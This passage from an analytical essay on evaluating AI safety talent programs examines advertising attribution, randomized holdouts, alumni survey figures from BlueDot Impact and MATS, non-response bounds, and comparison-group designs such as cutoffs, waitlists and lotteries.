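The true effect was much smaller for purchases than for page views, and the better of the two methods overstated it about threefold for page views and nearly fivefold for purchases. Applying for a course has similar stages, from visiting a page to starting a form to submitting it. If page visits double after a video, applications may rise much less. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because platforms do not usually keep a full record of why each person saw an advert. YouTube likewise recommends videos about AI risk to people it expects to watch them, and a fellowship has far less data about those viewers than Facebook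 has about its users.

Attribution may be more accurate for little-known programs. In the 2018 analysis, the estimates were closer to the truth for registrations and page views than for purchases. Gordon and colleagues suggest that people rarely find a registration page on their own, so most who reach it come because of an advert. By the same reasoning, a tracked link to a new course that few viewers have heard of should be more reliable than a link to MATS in the last week before its deadline.

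Even a slight difference between an advert's audience and everyone else can hide its effect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, imagine an advert that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 for each extra sale, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if the target audience was already 10% more likely to buy, this difference would be 600 times the advert's effect. That figure is right only if 10% means ten percentage points. If 1.1% of the target audience would buy anyway, compared with 1% of other people, the difference is six times the advert's effect, which is still enough to make a useless advert look very profitable.

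### Holding out a random group

A randomized holdout avoids this problem because chance decides who can see an advert. Before the campaign starts, staff randomly select part of the target audience and withhold the advert from them. They then compare the application rate of this group with that of everyone else in the target audience, including people who could have seen the advert but never did. On Facebook, when someone in the held-out group would have seen the advert, the system shows them the next one in the auction instead.

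Since few people apply for a fellowship, the groups have to be large. Suppose one person in 10,000 would apply without the campaign, and staff want to know whether it doubles the rate to two. They accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists (5% significance), and want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling if it is real (80% power). With p₁ as the rate in the held-out group and p₂ as the rate in the other, the number of people needed in each group is:

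(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, the calculation is about 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.00000001, or 235,000 people in each group. On average, the test would compare about 24 applicants with 47. Detecting smaller effects requires far more people, and measuring more common outcomes requires fewer.

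| Rate without the campaign (per 10,000) | Rate with the campaign (per 10,000) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 785,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 16.5 million |
| 10 | 20 | 23,500 |

These figures assume that everyone in the first group sees the advert. If only 37% do, as in the retailer's campaign, a doubling among those who see it is only a 37% rise across the whole group, so each group needs about 1.4 million people.

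Testing for a doubling need not be expensive. The typical campaign that Lewis and Rao studied cost $0.14 per person. At that price, a campaign reaching 235,000 people would cost about $33,000. According to Gordon and colleagues, Facebook runs the experiments for free for qualifying advertisers. 80,000 Hours had a marketing budget in the millions, so it could probably have afforded holdouts for its social media adverts.

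Finding out whether a campaign was worth its cost is much harder. Lewis and Rao used 25 experiments with American retailers and financial firms that had spent a total of $2.8 million on adverts. In their typical retail case, the average customer spent $7 during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. To earn a 25% return, the adverts had to raise average spending by only 35 cents. A test with a million people in each group would usually detect this, but one with 100,000 in each group would miss it 74% of the time. In the published version of the research, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an experiment could leave a firm unsure whether it had lost half its money or made a healthy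 profit.

AI safety organizations would have the same difficulty if they weighted each career change by its expected impact, as 80,000 Hours did with its points. A chance difference of one or two highly rated people between the groups could easily outweigh the campaign's real effect, so the number of applicants would be a more practical outcome to measure.

An organization can randomize its own announcements of a documentary or podcast, even though it can't keep a random group from finding the release elsewhere. 80,000 Hours could email a random half of its roughly 562,500 newsletter subscribers about a documentary, tell the other half after the next fellowship deadline, and ask the fellowship how many applicants came from each half. With about 281,000 people in each group, the test could detect a doubling from one applicant per 10,000 to two, provided that nearly everyone opened the email.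 Some of the held-out subscribers would find the documentary on YouTube, so the test would measure the effect of the announcement and probably understate the effect of the documentary. The test would also be too small to measure hires directly. If one subscriber in 100,000 would get an AI safety job without the email, detecting a doubling would require about 2.35 million people in each group.

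## Following participants into jobs: BlueDot Impact and MATS

Few documentary viewers leave their names, but courses and fellowships have an application form for every participant, so their staff can follow up a year or two later to find out what each person is doing. BlueDot Impact and MATS have both tried this and published the share of participants who went on to work in AI safety. Their figures are hard to compare because the two organizations differ in how they define that work and how they treat people they could not trace.

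### Surveys, profiles and employers

Program staff usually start with an alumni survey. Former participants know what they work on and can report things that aren't in public records, such as jobs they applied for and didn't get. But many people don't reply, and programs rarely publish the response rate. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs and found only two that gave it for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. One program claimed that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but she found that claim only in its recruitment posts.

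Staff can also look people up on LinkedIn, on personal websites and in conference proceedings. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, recommends this partly because it doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. But a job title may not show whether someone works on safety. One MATS alum was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, as a "Member of Technical Staff" to study model organisms (AI models deliberately trained to misbehave). An engineer who makes Anthropic's products faster could have the same title. Staff also need permission or another legal basis to use old application records for these searches, since people supplied them for a different purpose. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent box to the application form.

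80,000 Hours surveys employers to count placements, and employers can also judge how well someone is doing. But they cannot report on people who work independently or are studying for a doctorate, and they may not know that a colleague once took a BlueDot course. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about the skills employers needed. It did not use the interviews to check where its alumni had ended up.

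Whichever method staff use, the answer can go out of date. High Impact Professionals, another career program, removed a small number of career changes from its totals because they never happened.

### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers. Staff estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 people were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

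BlueDot gives this as 37% of the 342, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%. The choice of denominator matters more, because the 342 are people who received an offer, and in 2022 staff had no reliable record of who attended or did the reading. BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates", but some of them may have dropped out after two weeks.

The next year's course suggests that this could be a large problem. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that only 17% of participants in the February 2023 course submitted a final project. At the same rate, about 58 people would have submitted one in 2022, so at least 65 of the 123 who reached the field would not have finished the course. They could still have benefited, since a few weeks of reading and discussion might change someone's mind, but it would be odd to call them graduates.

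A figure for people who moved into the field must also exclude the 18 who already worked on AI safety. Without them, 105 of 324 people moved in, or 32%, assuming all 18 stayed in the field. If three of them had left, 108 of the others must have moved in.

Staff looked for everyone in the evaluation, which is an important advantage over an ordinary survey. People who didn't reply and left no trace online were counted as not working on AI safety, so in this respect 36% is more likely to be too low than too high. But BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as a sign of AI safety work, and they had an interest in finding it. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 123 came from survey answers and how many from searches.

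### Why the rise is not the course's effect

The number of people working on AI safety rose by 105, from 18 to 123, but 85 of those 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. If Ruth, the invented engineer from Leeds, had applied in 2022 after watching a video, she would have been one of the 85. She would have counted toward the rise even if she had found her job through a friend.

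The other 20 had either planned a different career or not planned one at all. After comparing their applications with what they did next and their survey answers, staff believed that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course. Taken literally, "most" means 11 to 19 people, or 3% to 6% of those who received offers. In the conclusion of its write-up, however, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20. For the other 85, BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do better in them, and it doesn't estimate how much sooner.

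Other changes between the two counts would have raised the number even among people who had never taken the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew a great deal of attention to AI. BlueDot itself notes that there were far more opportunities in AI safety by the time of the evaluation. Some participants were presumably students in 2022 and would have needed a job of some kind by 2024.

The two counts also came from different evidence. Staff used application forms and CVs for the first, and survey answers, blog posts and anything else they could find online for the second. The extra sources made them more likely to find signs of AI safety work in the second count, so the first may have left out some people who were already doing such work in 2022.

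### BlueDot's later courses

BlueDot does not appear to have published a similar evaluation of any later course. Its own figures are incomplete, and a dash in the table marks a number it does not seem to have published. The 2022 application and offer figures and all the project rates cover only alignment courses.

| Year | Applications | Offers | People trained | Completion | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
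| 2022 | 450 | 342 | 400 | No reliable record | 123 working on AI safety in early 2024 |
| 2023 | – | – | 900 | 17% submitted a project (February) | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 3,500 | 36% (March) and 50% (June) submitted a project | – |
| 2025 | 200–300, period unclear | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 | – | – | Over 10,000 in total | – | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months, date of courses unknown |

Even the column for people trained is hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants for 2022, more than the 342 offers for the alignment course. The 400 may include discussion leaders or people on another course.

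It is also unclear whether 900 and 3,500 are yearly figures or running totals. By the end of 2024, BlueDot had trained about 4,800 people if they are yearly, or 3,500 if they are running totals. Running totals seem more likely, because BlueDot claimed just over 6,000 alumni in March 2026. If the figures were yearly, it would have added only about 1,200 people in the 15 months after a year in which it trained 3,500.

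The lower total in BlueDot Impact's 2025 job advert was probably out of date, because BlueDot had used the same figure, "over 2,000", in a post written when its courses still lasted 12 weeks.

Completion has improved. Half of the participants in the June 2024 alignment course submitted a project, and 28% submitted one that judges rated as high-quality, up from 15% in the March course. Attendance at the eighth session fell slightly, from 71% in March to 67% in June, possibly because BlueDot had added an extra week. Jones explains that staff use such measures as stand-ins for career outcomes because, even with perfect information about graduates, they would have to wait a long time for results. Many people need more training before they can contribute much. He also mentions an internal project to measure careers more directly.

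More project submissions are good news for the course, but they can lower the job rate among people who submit. Suppose 100 people take a course, 25 submit a project and 10 of those 25 get a job in AI safety, a rate of 40%. If better support leads another 25 people to submit a project and two of them get jobs, the rate falls to 24%, even though two more people have jobs.

### Tracing the 25% claim

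BlueDot Impact writes on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It does not define "impactful", give the number of graduates or explain its method, as Thomas-Walters also pointed out.

The claim has changed slightly in repetition. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an apparently machine-written summary of the homepage, states that 25% of graduates "report" landing such roles, which suggests a survey, but BlueDot's own sentence doesn't mention one. It also says that over 6,000 alumni have been "placed" at organizations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas BlueDot had only put its alumni total above a set of employers' logos.

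The summary is still useful because it includes a copy of the homepage from March 2026, which already gave the 25% figure next to a total of 6,000 alumni. By October the total had passed 10,000 and the share was still 25%. It would probably have changed by at least a point or two if staff had recalculated it as the group grew by two-thirds, so the figure may well come from one earlier group of graduates. It can hardly describe the roughly 4,000 people added since March, most of whom had not yet had six months to find a role.

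In the description of its technical course, BlueDot Impact writes that it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them are now working on making AI go well. A 25% rate would mean more than 2,500 people, which few would describe as hundreds. If "100s" means fewer than 1,000, a 25% rate would require fewer than 4,000 graduates.

Both statements could still be true. BlueDot may count people as graduates only if they finish, and many of the 10,000 may be too recent to include. "Impactful roles" may also cover work outside AI, such as biosecurity, or roles that people have since left. BlueDot seems to come closest to a definition in the post about its 12-week courses, which gives starting an organization and changing careers as examples of making an impact. These examples don't make clear whether a fellowship, a part-time role or a move from one AI safety job to another would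 count.

The drop from 36% in 2022 to 25% is not evidence that BlueDot's results have got worse, because the two figures measure different things. The 36% was the share of everyone who received an offer who were doing AI safety work about two years after applying. The 25% covers only graduates, and counts a broader, or at least vaguer, kind of role within six months. Six months is also a short time to change careers. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that his program's most valuable results, such as new organizations and senior hires, typically take six to 18 months to appear.

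### Who answered the MATS survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the combined figure as 78%.

Fifty-four percent of survey respondents, or about 39 people, had got past the first round of interviews for at least one job. MATS reports that 64% accepted an offer, but this is a share of the people in that group who gave details, so it comes to at most 25 people, or 35% of all respondents. More people, 35 in total, were working or interning on alignment or control, presumably because some got their positions without a formal hiring process or started their own organizations.

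The 78% leaves out more than half of the alumni. If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not answer. About 56 of the 72 respondents were in one of the two groups. The lowest possible share assumes that none of the 85 were, and the highest assumes that all of them were:

Lowest: 56 ÷ 157 = 36%

Highest: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

These are non-response bounds, which hold whatever the reason people did not reply, as long as respondents described their work correctly. The gap between them always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 54 percentage points. An ordinary margin of error for a survey of 72 people would be about ten points either way, but it assumes that chance decided who replied.

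Neither extreme is likely. The table gives the result under four assumptions about the people who did not answer.

| How likely the 85 were to be in the field | Alumni in the field | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None of them were | 56 | 36% |
| Half as likely as respondents | 89 | 57% |
| As likely as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All of them were | 141 | 90% |

The true figure is probably between the second and third rows. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, and those unhappy with how things turned out may not want to. But some people don't respond because they are busy with the kind of job MATS hoped they would get.

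Looking people up would narrow the range. If MATS staff searched for the 85 and found 40 in AI safety work and 25 in other work, with no clear answer for the remaining 20, the share would be between 61% (96 of 157) and 74% (116 of 157). At ten minutes a person, the search would take about 14 hours. ML4Good tried something related in 2026. Prompted by Thomas-Walters's audit, it published its impact assessment, which included the response rate and tried to extrapolate to people who had not replied.

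### Newer figures from MATS

MATS has since published two higher-profile percentages without explaining how it calculated them. In a 2025 advertisement for its ninth program, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. By 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part and 75% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security.

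The fall from 80% to 75% may only reflect a change in who was counted. The earlier figure left out recent graduates, who have had the least time to find work, and the later one seems to include them. A real decline is also possible, since MATS has grown quickly and more people are competing for jobs.

The 80% is within the bounds from the 2024 survey, but those bounds are wide enough to include almost any plausible number. For 80% of the first four programs' alumni to have been in the field in 2024, about 70 of the 85 people who did not answer (82%) would have had to be in it, a higher rate than among those who replied. MATS may have reached the 80% by looking up profiles, or some alumni may have entered the field after the survey. If the figure comes from surveys alone, it is probably too high.

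The analysis of MATS's 2025 survey does not establish what share of alumni work in AI safety, because only 123 of about 450 alumni responded (about 27%). Even if all 123 were working in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 27% to 100%.

The breakdown by employer also looks unreliable. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports in its written summary that 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but its table, which covers 106 of the respondents, shows a range of 83% to 100%. For one group of 18 people from summer 2025, the table lists 94% at safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Some overlap is possible, since a company can have a safety team, but it is hard to believe that all 18 had joined a frontier lab so soon. Someone probably miscoded the answers.

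Clay tried to measure the same thing from outside the programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He called this result preliminary, and suggestive rather than conclusive. Using profiles avoids the bias that comes from relying on survey replies, but someone still had to judge from each profile whether the person worked in AI safety.

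Funders may have better evidence. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations. He also said that MATS was working on an updated analysis.

### Which jobs count

The share of alumni working in AI safety depends heavily on what counts as AI safety work. MATS reports that 61% of the people who stayed for its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. According to the same report, as of December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, 6% were at technical safety organizations, 6% were building skills in other industry jobs, and 17% had not found employment.

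| Who counts as working in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees of technical safety organizations | 6% |
| The above and independent researchers | 39% |
| The above and PhD students | 61% |
| MATS's full-time figure and people doing "some" safety-related work | 83% |

The first three rows add up to the 61% that MATS reports, which suggests that MATS counted independent researchers and PhD students as working full-time on AI safety. But the breakdown omits 16% of the group, so MATS might have reached 61% another way. Depending on the definition, the result for the same people at about the same time can range from 6% to 83%.

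Programs have good reasons to count independent researchers. Marius Hobbhahn did independent alignment research before he became head of Apollo Research, a technical alignment organization in London. But some people do independent research because nobody has hired them. One respondent to the 2024 survey had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints, and found living on short-term grants too stressful. In the same survey, 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations. If a program counts people nobody has hired together with permanent employees, it is harder to see whether the field has enough jobs for them.

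PhD students are a similar case. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS in summer 2022 to a PhD in computer science, and he has worked on testing alignment at Anthropic since 2024. He would have been a student in a 2023 survey and an employee in a 2025 survey, though he was on the same path throughout. Other doctorates have less to do with AI safety. One MATS alum was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

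Programs can also count people they are still supporting. MATS accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for its funded extension, so six months after the main program, many fellows will be working full-time on AI safety because MATS is paying them to. BlueDot's six-month figure may have the same problem if it counts people who receive its career-transition grants. Some people also go on to another fellowship, which isn't quite a job. In Clay's data, 11% did so after the fellowship he was studying.

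These choices affect how media compare. Suppose 20 fellows first heard of AI risk from a podcast and another 20 from a documentary. Two years later, four of the podcast group have jobs at safety organizations and ten are doing PhDs, while eight of the documentary group have jobs and two are doing PhDs. The podcast leads by 14 to ten if PhDs count, but the documentary leads by eight to four if they don't. A program can avoid this problem by publishing the number in each category, so that readers can add up the ones they care about.

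People who work at AI companies are the hardest to classify. Some study how to make models safer, and others make them more powerful, which critics of programs like MATS fear will add to the danger. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS later published a correction listing three alumni of its early programs who had chosen that answer. Two of them had first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. Adding only those two would raise the share to 3 of 74, or 4%.

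Two of the three described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and "Pretraining team at Anthropic". The third described working on start-ups to boost AI safety at an incubator run by the company Entrepreneur First. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. It usually makes models more capable, though someone on that team could also work on making them safer, as the first description suggests. The person at the incubator seems to have been trying to improve safety, despite choosing the capabilities category. A program that relied only on the boxes people ticked would have misclassified at least one of the three.

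The survey's categories also leave out some people who clearly belong in the count. One alum wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government, which is neither alignment nor control, so they would probably not have counted toward the 78%.

A simple share also treats everyone outside the field alike. An alum who becomes a schoolteacher and one who speeds up the development of dangerous AI both count as zero. 80,000 Hours could rate a career change negatively under its old points system, but neither MATS nor BlueDot subtracts anything from its published share.

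## Estimating what would have happened without the program

Even with a perfect count of alumni in AI safety jobs, MATS and BlueDot would not know how many would have got those jobs anyway. Programs almost always try to find out by asking alumni. None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Clay, who compiled the 600 fellowship profiles behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, left the question open and asked for collaborators to help answer it.

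### Asking participants

At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. In response, 24% said they would be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% working at a tech company on something other than alignment, 13% doing alignment research with a mentor, and 13% taking classes.

Between 24% and 37% of the scholars expected to be doing alignment research without the program. The exact share is unclear because MATS reports that people could give more than one answer, although they were asked to pick the category that fitted best.

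The most common answer, independent alignment research, is also one of the two categories behind MATS's claim that 78% of alumni were working in the field. Those alumni came from earlier cohorts, but the same measure would count a scholar who does independent research after MATS as a success even if they would have done so without the program.

MATS asked about only one winter. A student who would have taken classes might still have joined an AI safety team two years later, and someone researching alone might have given up by spring. The question also assumed that every other program still existed. One scholar would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, a similar program in Berkeley, or continued a PhD if Astra had not existed either. Astra is the relevant comparison for a funder deciding whether to support MATS, while the PhD is the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to support fellowships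 at all.

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked about publications and reported that 78% "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything on alignment, so the 78% is presumably a share of those 49 or so people, or about 38. MATS did not publish how many chose each answer. If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, MATS was responsible for between about 10 publications (if all 38 people chose "possibly") and about 29 (if they all chose "probably").

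The answers also mixed up different kinds of influence. One alum, who had organized two conferences, reported that probably no version of this would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped it up by less than six months and by more than six months. MATS can't have sped up something that would never have happened without it. The alum may have had different conferences in mind for different answers, but the published results don't show whether that was the case.

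Hindsight makes these questions harder to answer, because alumni remember what happened after MATS and can only imagine the alternative. Someone who got a job through her mentor remembers the introduction clearly but doesn't know who else might have introduced her to an employer. Gratitude probably also leads alumni to overstate the program's influence, since MATS gave them housing, an office and a group of friends, and MATS was asking the questions. 80,000 Hours learned from its funder's follow-up that people can sincerely describe a large influence and then a much smaller one when someone else asks in more detail.

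People can also value a program that did not do what it was meant to. In a guest article published by NextBillion, the staff of a program that advised farmers describe surveying participants alongside a randomized trial in 2024. More farmers would recommend the program than would not, but in the trial it did not increase their knowledge of good farming practices, which was its main goal.

Testimonials from the most successful alumni have the same weakness. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, a study of the teaching program Teach For America, notes that advocates of American service programs cite famous alumni such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who was in the Peace Corps. Hastings might have started Netflix anyway. In his reply to Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. As a founder, Hobbhahn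 knows how the organization came about, so his statement is stronger evidence than a ticked box, but he cannot know whether other people would have started something similar with the same funding.

In the alumni survey, 30% also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. She may be right, but the answer could also mean that these alumni thought the mentoring was worth more than the money. Some told MATS that they had savings or were taking the free housing and food into account.

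A program would get better answers by asking every applicant, before it announces its decisions, to write down what they would do if rejected. Staff could check a year later how many of the rejected applicants had done it. If hardly any of those who planned to research alone had kept it up, for example, that would suggest the program made more difference to fellows with the same plan than they thought.

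Hiring an outside assessor doesn't solve the problem if the assessor can study only participants. AI Safety Camp, which has run research projects for newcomers since 2018, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research because its staff were too short-handed to do a proper follow-up and wanted to test their own beliefs. Of the 17 programs in the audit, it was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the estimate least flattering to itself. The assessors found that some participants' involvement in AI safety appeared to jump, but warned that the camp draws people who are already interested and may have entered the field without it. Critics have pointed out that the camp paid for the work. Kidd thought it had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger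 weakness, and an assessor paid by someone else would have had the same problem.

### Causing a move, bringing it forward and improving the work

Kidd's main reply to Thomas-Walters was that MATS aims above all to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it is fine if some hires would have happened anyway. A program can help in three ways, which differ greatly in value. Suppose that Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, will work in AI safety for ten years after her fellowship.

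| Effect of the fellowship | What Ruth would have done without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the move | Stayed a database engineer | 10 years |
| Brings the move forward | Entered the field a year later | 1 year |
| Improves her work by 10% | Entered at the same time, with less training | The equivalent of 1 year |

In practice, nobody knows which row Ruth belongs in. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she would never have entered AI safety without the fellowship, a 50% chance that she would have entered a year later, and a 30% chance that she would have entered at the same time. Without the fellowship, she would have worked an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.5 years in the field. With it, she works ten years, each 10% more useful, which is equivalent to 11 years without the improvement. The expected gain is 3.5 years, made up of 2 years from causing the move, 0.5 from bringing it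 forward and 1 from making her work more useful.

If gratitude leads Ruth to put the chance that she would never have entered the field without the program at 40% instead of 20%, and the chance of a year's delay at 30%, the estimated gain rises by half, to 5.3 years.

The balance also depends on how much time is left. If only the next three years matter, because advanced AI arrives after that, the same assumptions give a gain of 1.4 years. Bringing the move forward still accounts for 0.5 of those years, so its share of the gain rises from a seventh to more than a third. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so it makes sense for him to care about speed.

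A program's effect can be negative. One MATS alum thought that without the program they would have spent more time learning to code. Another would probably not have gone into technical research, and wasn't confident that the change was for the better.

A single follow-up can't show whether a fellowship got someone a job they would never have had or only got them one sooner. Suppose Ruth gets a job 12 months after applying, and a rejected applicant just like her gets one after 24 months. The fellowship will seem to have made all the difference if staff check at 18 months, and none if they check at 30. It actually got her the job a year sooner, which staff can find out by recording the date of each applicant's first job in the field. Thomas-Walters made a similar point to Kidd, whose alumni survey found that 10% said MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by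 one to six months. Comparing their publication dates with those of people who did not get in would test these claims.

### Comparing participants with people who did not get in

Selective programs reject most applicants and keep their contact details, so they already have people to compare with their alumni. Each way of choosing the comparison group depends on a different assumption.

| Comparison group | What has to be true |
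|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | Without the program, they would have done as well as the people admitted |
| Applicants just below a cutoff score | People on either side of the cutoff are alike, and nothing else changes there |
| Waitlisted applicants | Whether someone gets a place depends on other people's decisions and not on her own ability |
| Losers of a lottery | The draw was random, and staff trace winners and losers equally well |
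| Similar people who never applied | Staff can measure everything that affects both who applies and who succeeds |

Impact Academy evaluated Future Academy, a free program that ran from October 2022 to April 2023, by comparing its fellows with the best rejected applicants. The fellows, most of them new to effective altruism, attended four weekend retreats, worked on a project with a mentor and received coaching. *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* found that 92% of the fellows reported changing their careers in ways they thought would have more impact, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants. At face value, the program was responsible for 21 of the 92 percentage points, or less than a quarter.

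Even this comparison is weak. Staff wrote to 30 rejected applicants, offering a $20 gift card, and 14 replied, so the 71% represents ten people. Depending on what the other 16 did, the true share among the 30 could be anywhere from 33% to 87%. With groups this small, the gap could also be due to chance. Staff had chosen the fellows because they seemed more promising, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without the program. Four of the 14 had also done something similar to Future Academy, so the comparison is between the program and whatever rejected applicants do next, rather than doing nothing. That is the right comparison for estimating the effect of one program, but it would understate the combined effect of all such programs.

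Staff also scored each fellow's expected contribution before and after the program, and multiplied the increase by the share they attributed to Future Academy. For example, a fellow who rose from 2 to 10, with the program 10% responsible, would add (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 to the total. The total was 22.8, and about four fellows accounted for most of it. The rejected applicants' final scores were 40% lower than the fellows', but staff had not scored them before the program, so the gap at the start is unknown. The shares attributed to the program, about 50% for the strongest fellows, were based on estimates by the fellows and staff, so the result still depends on the guesswork that a comparison group is supposed to remove.

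### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which uses the scores that programs already give applicants. Staff plot each applicant's score against a later outcome, such as whether they were working full-time on AI safety after 18 months. They then fit one line for applicants above the admission cutoff and another for those below. If the outcome jumps at the cutoff, and applicants just above and below it are otherwise alike, the jump is the effect of getting in.

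There is some evidence that applicants near a cutoff are alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early in their careers and again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so small differences in the early ratings meant little. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

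MATS could match its application records to alumni publications and survey answers, but it would still be difficult to run a cutoff study, which compares applicants who scored just above and just below a threshold. Before summer 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applicants, so there was no common score. Summer 2026 had a common score, but a high score only let people apply to streams. Suppose that passing the cutoff gave a borderline applicant a 10% chance of a place, and that a place raised her chance of an AI safety job by 20 percentage points. Passing the cutoff would then raise the share of borderline applicants who get such jobs by only two points. With 300 people on each side of the cutoff, about a fifth of whom get such jobs, staff could reliably detect only a gap of nine points or more.

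The score also partly predicted whom mentors would rank, at least over a wider range of scores. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked about 11% of the applicants below the cutoff whom a language model recommended, compared with about 19% of those who passed normally. The recommended applicants were not a random sample of those below the cutoff, and some may have scored well below it.

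A reader who had rated hundreds of candidates for ML4Good raised a different objection. He agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates differed little, but ML4Good runs its bootcamps mostly for the best three, who he thought often had more impact than the other 12 combined. A cutoff study compares only applicants near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference to borderline ones. That is plausible but untested, and an outstanding applicant may not know anybody in AI safety. Her design would help a funder decide whether a program should grow from 60 places to 70, but not whether it should exist.

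### The waitlist

The 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waitlist look like a better comparison group for the 126 who received offers, because mentors had ranked all of them. To see how large an effect this comparison could detect, suppose that half of all 189 later work in AI safety. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the smallest reliably detectable gap between the groups is about:

2.8 × √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/126 + 1/63)] = 0.22

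If 60% of the waitlisted group went into AI safety, staff could be fairly sure of detecting a difference in one cohort only if about 80% of the people with offers did. A ten-point increase would be well worth having, but a study of one cohort would usually miss it. Detecting it would take about 590 people with offers and 290 on the waitlist, or nearly five cohorts. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect that much data in under two years if it recorded the waitlist each time.

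The calculation assumes that everyone with an offer took part and nobody on the waitlist did, but 18 people had not accepted their offers. If MATS filled the remaining 12 of its 120 places from the waitlist, then 86% of the people with offers and 19% of those on the waitlist became fellows. For the two groups to differ by 22 points, the fellowship would then have to raise a person's chances by about 33 points.

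The waitlist is also not random, because streams made offers to their top choices and waitlisted their lower ones, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. If the waitlisted people were already ten percentage points less likely to enter the field, only 12 points of a 22-point gap would be the program's effect.

Staff could reduce this bias by comparing only the last person to get an offer from each stream with the first person the stream waitlisted. The waitlisted person missed out only because the stream ran out of places, so the two may be very similar. But with 50 such pairs, staff could only detect a gap of at least about 28 percentage points.

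These numbers are too small to show what a video producer would most like to know, whether a fellowship matters more to people who arrive from a video than to people who already have friends in the field. If an eighth of the waitlist had come from videos, the comparison group for video viewers would be eight people.

### Admitting people by lottery

A lottery avoids these problems, just as a random holdout does in advertising. Some American charter schools have to hold a lottery when too many children apply, and economists compare the children who win with those who lose.

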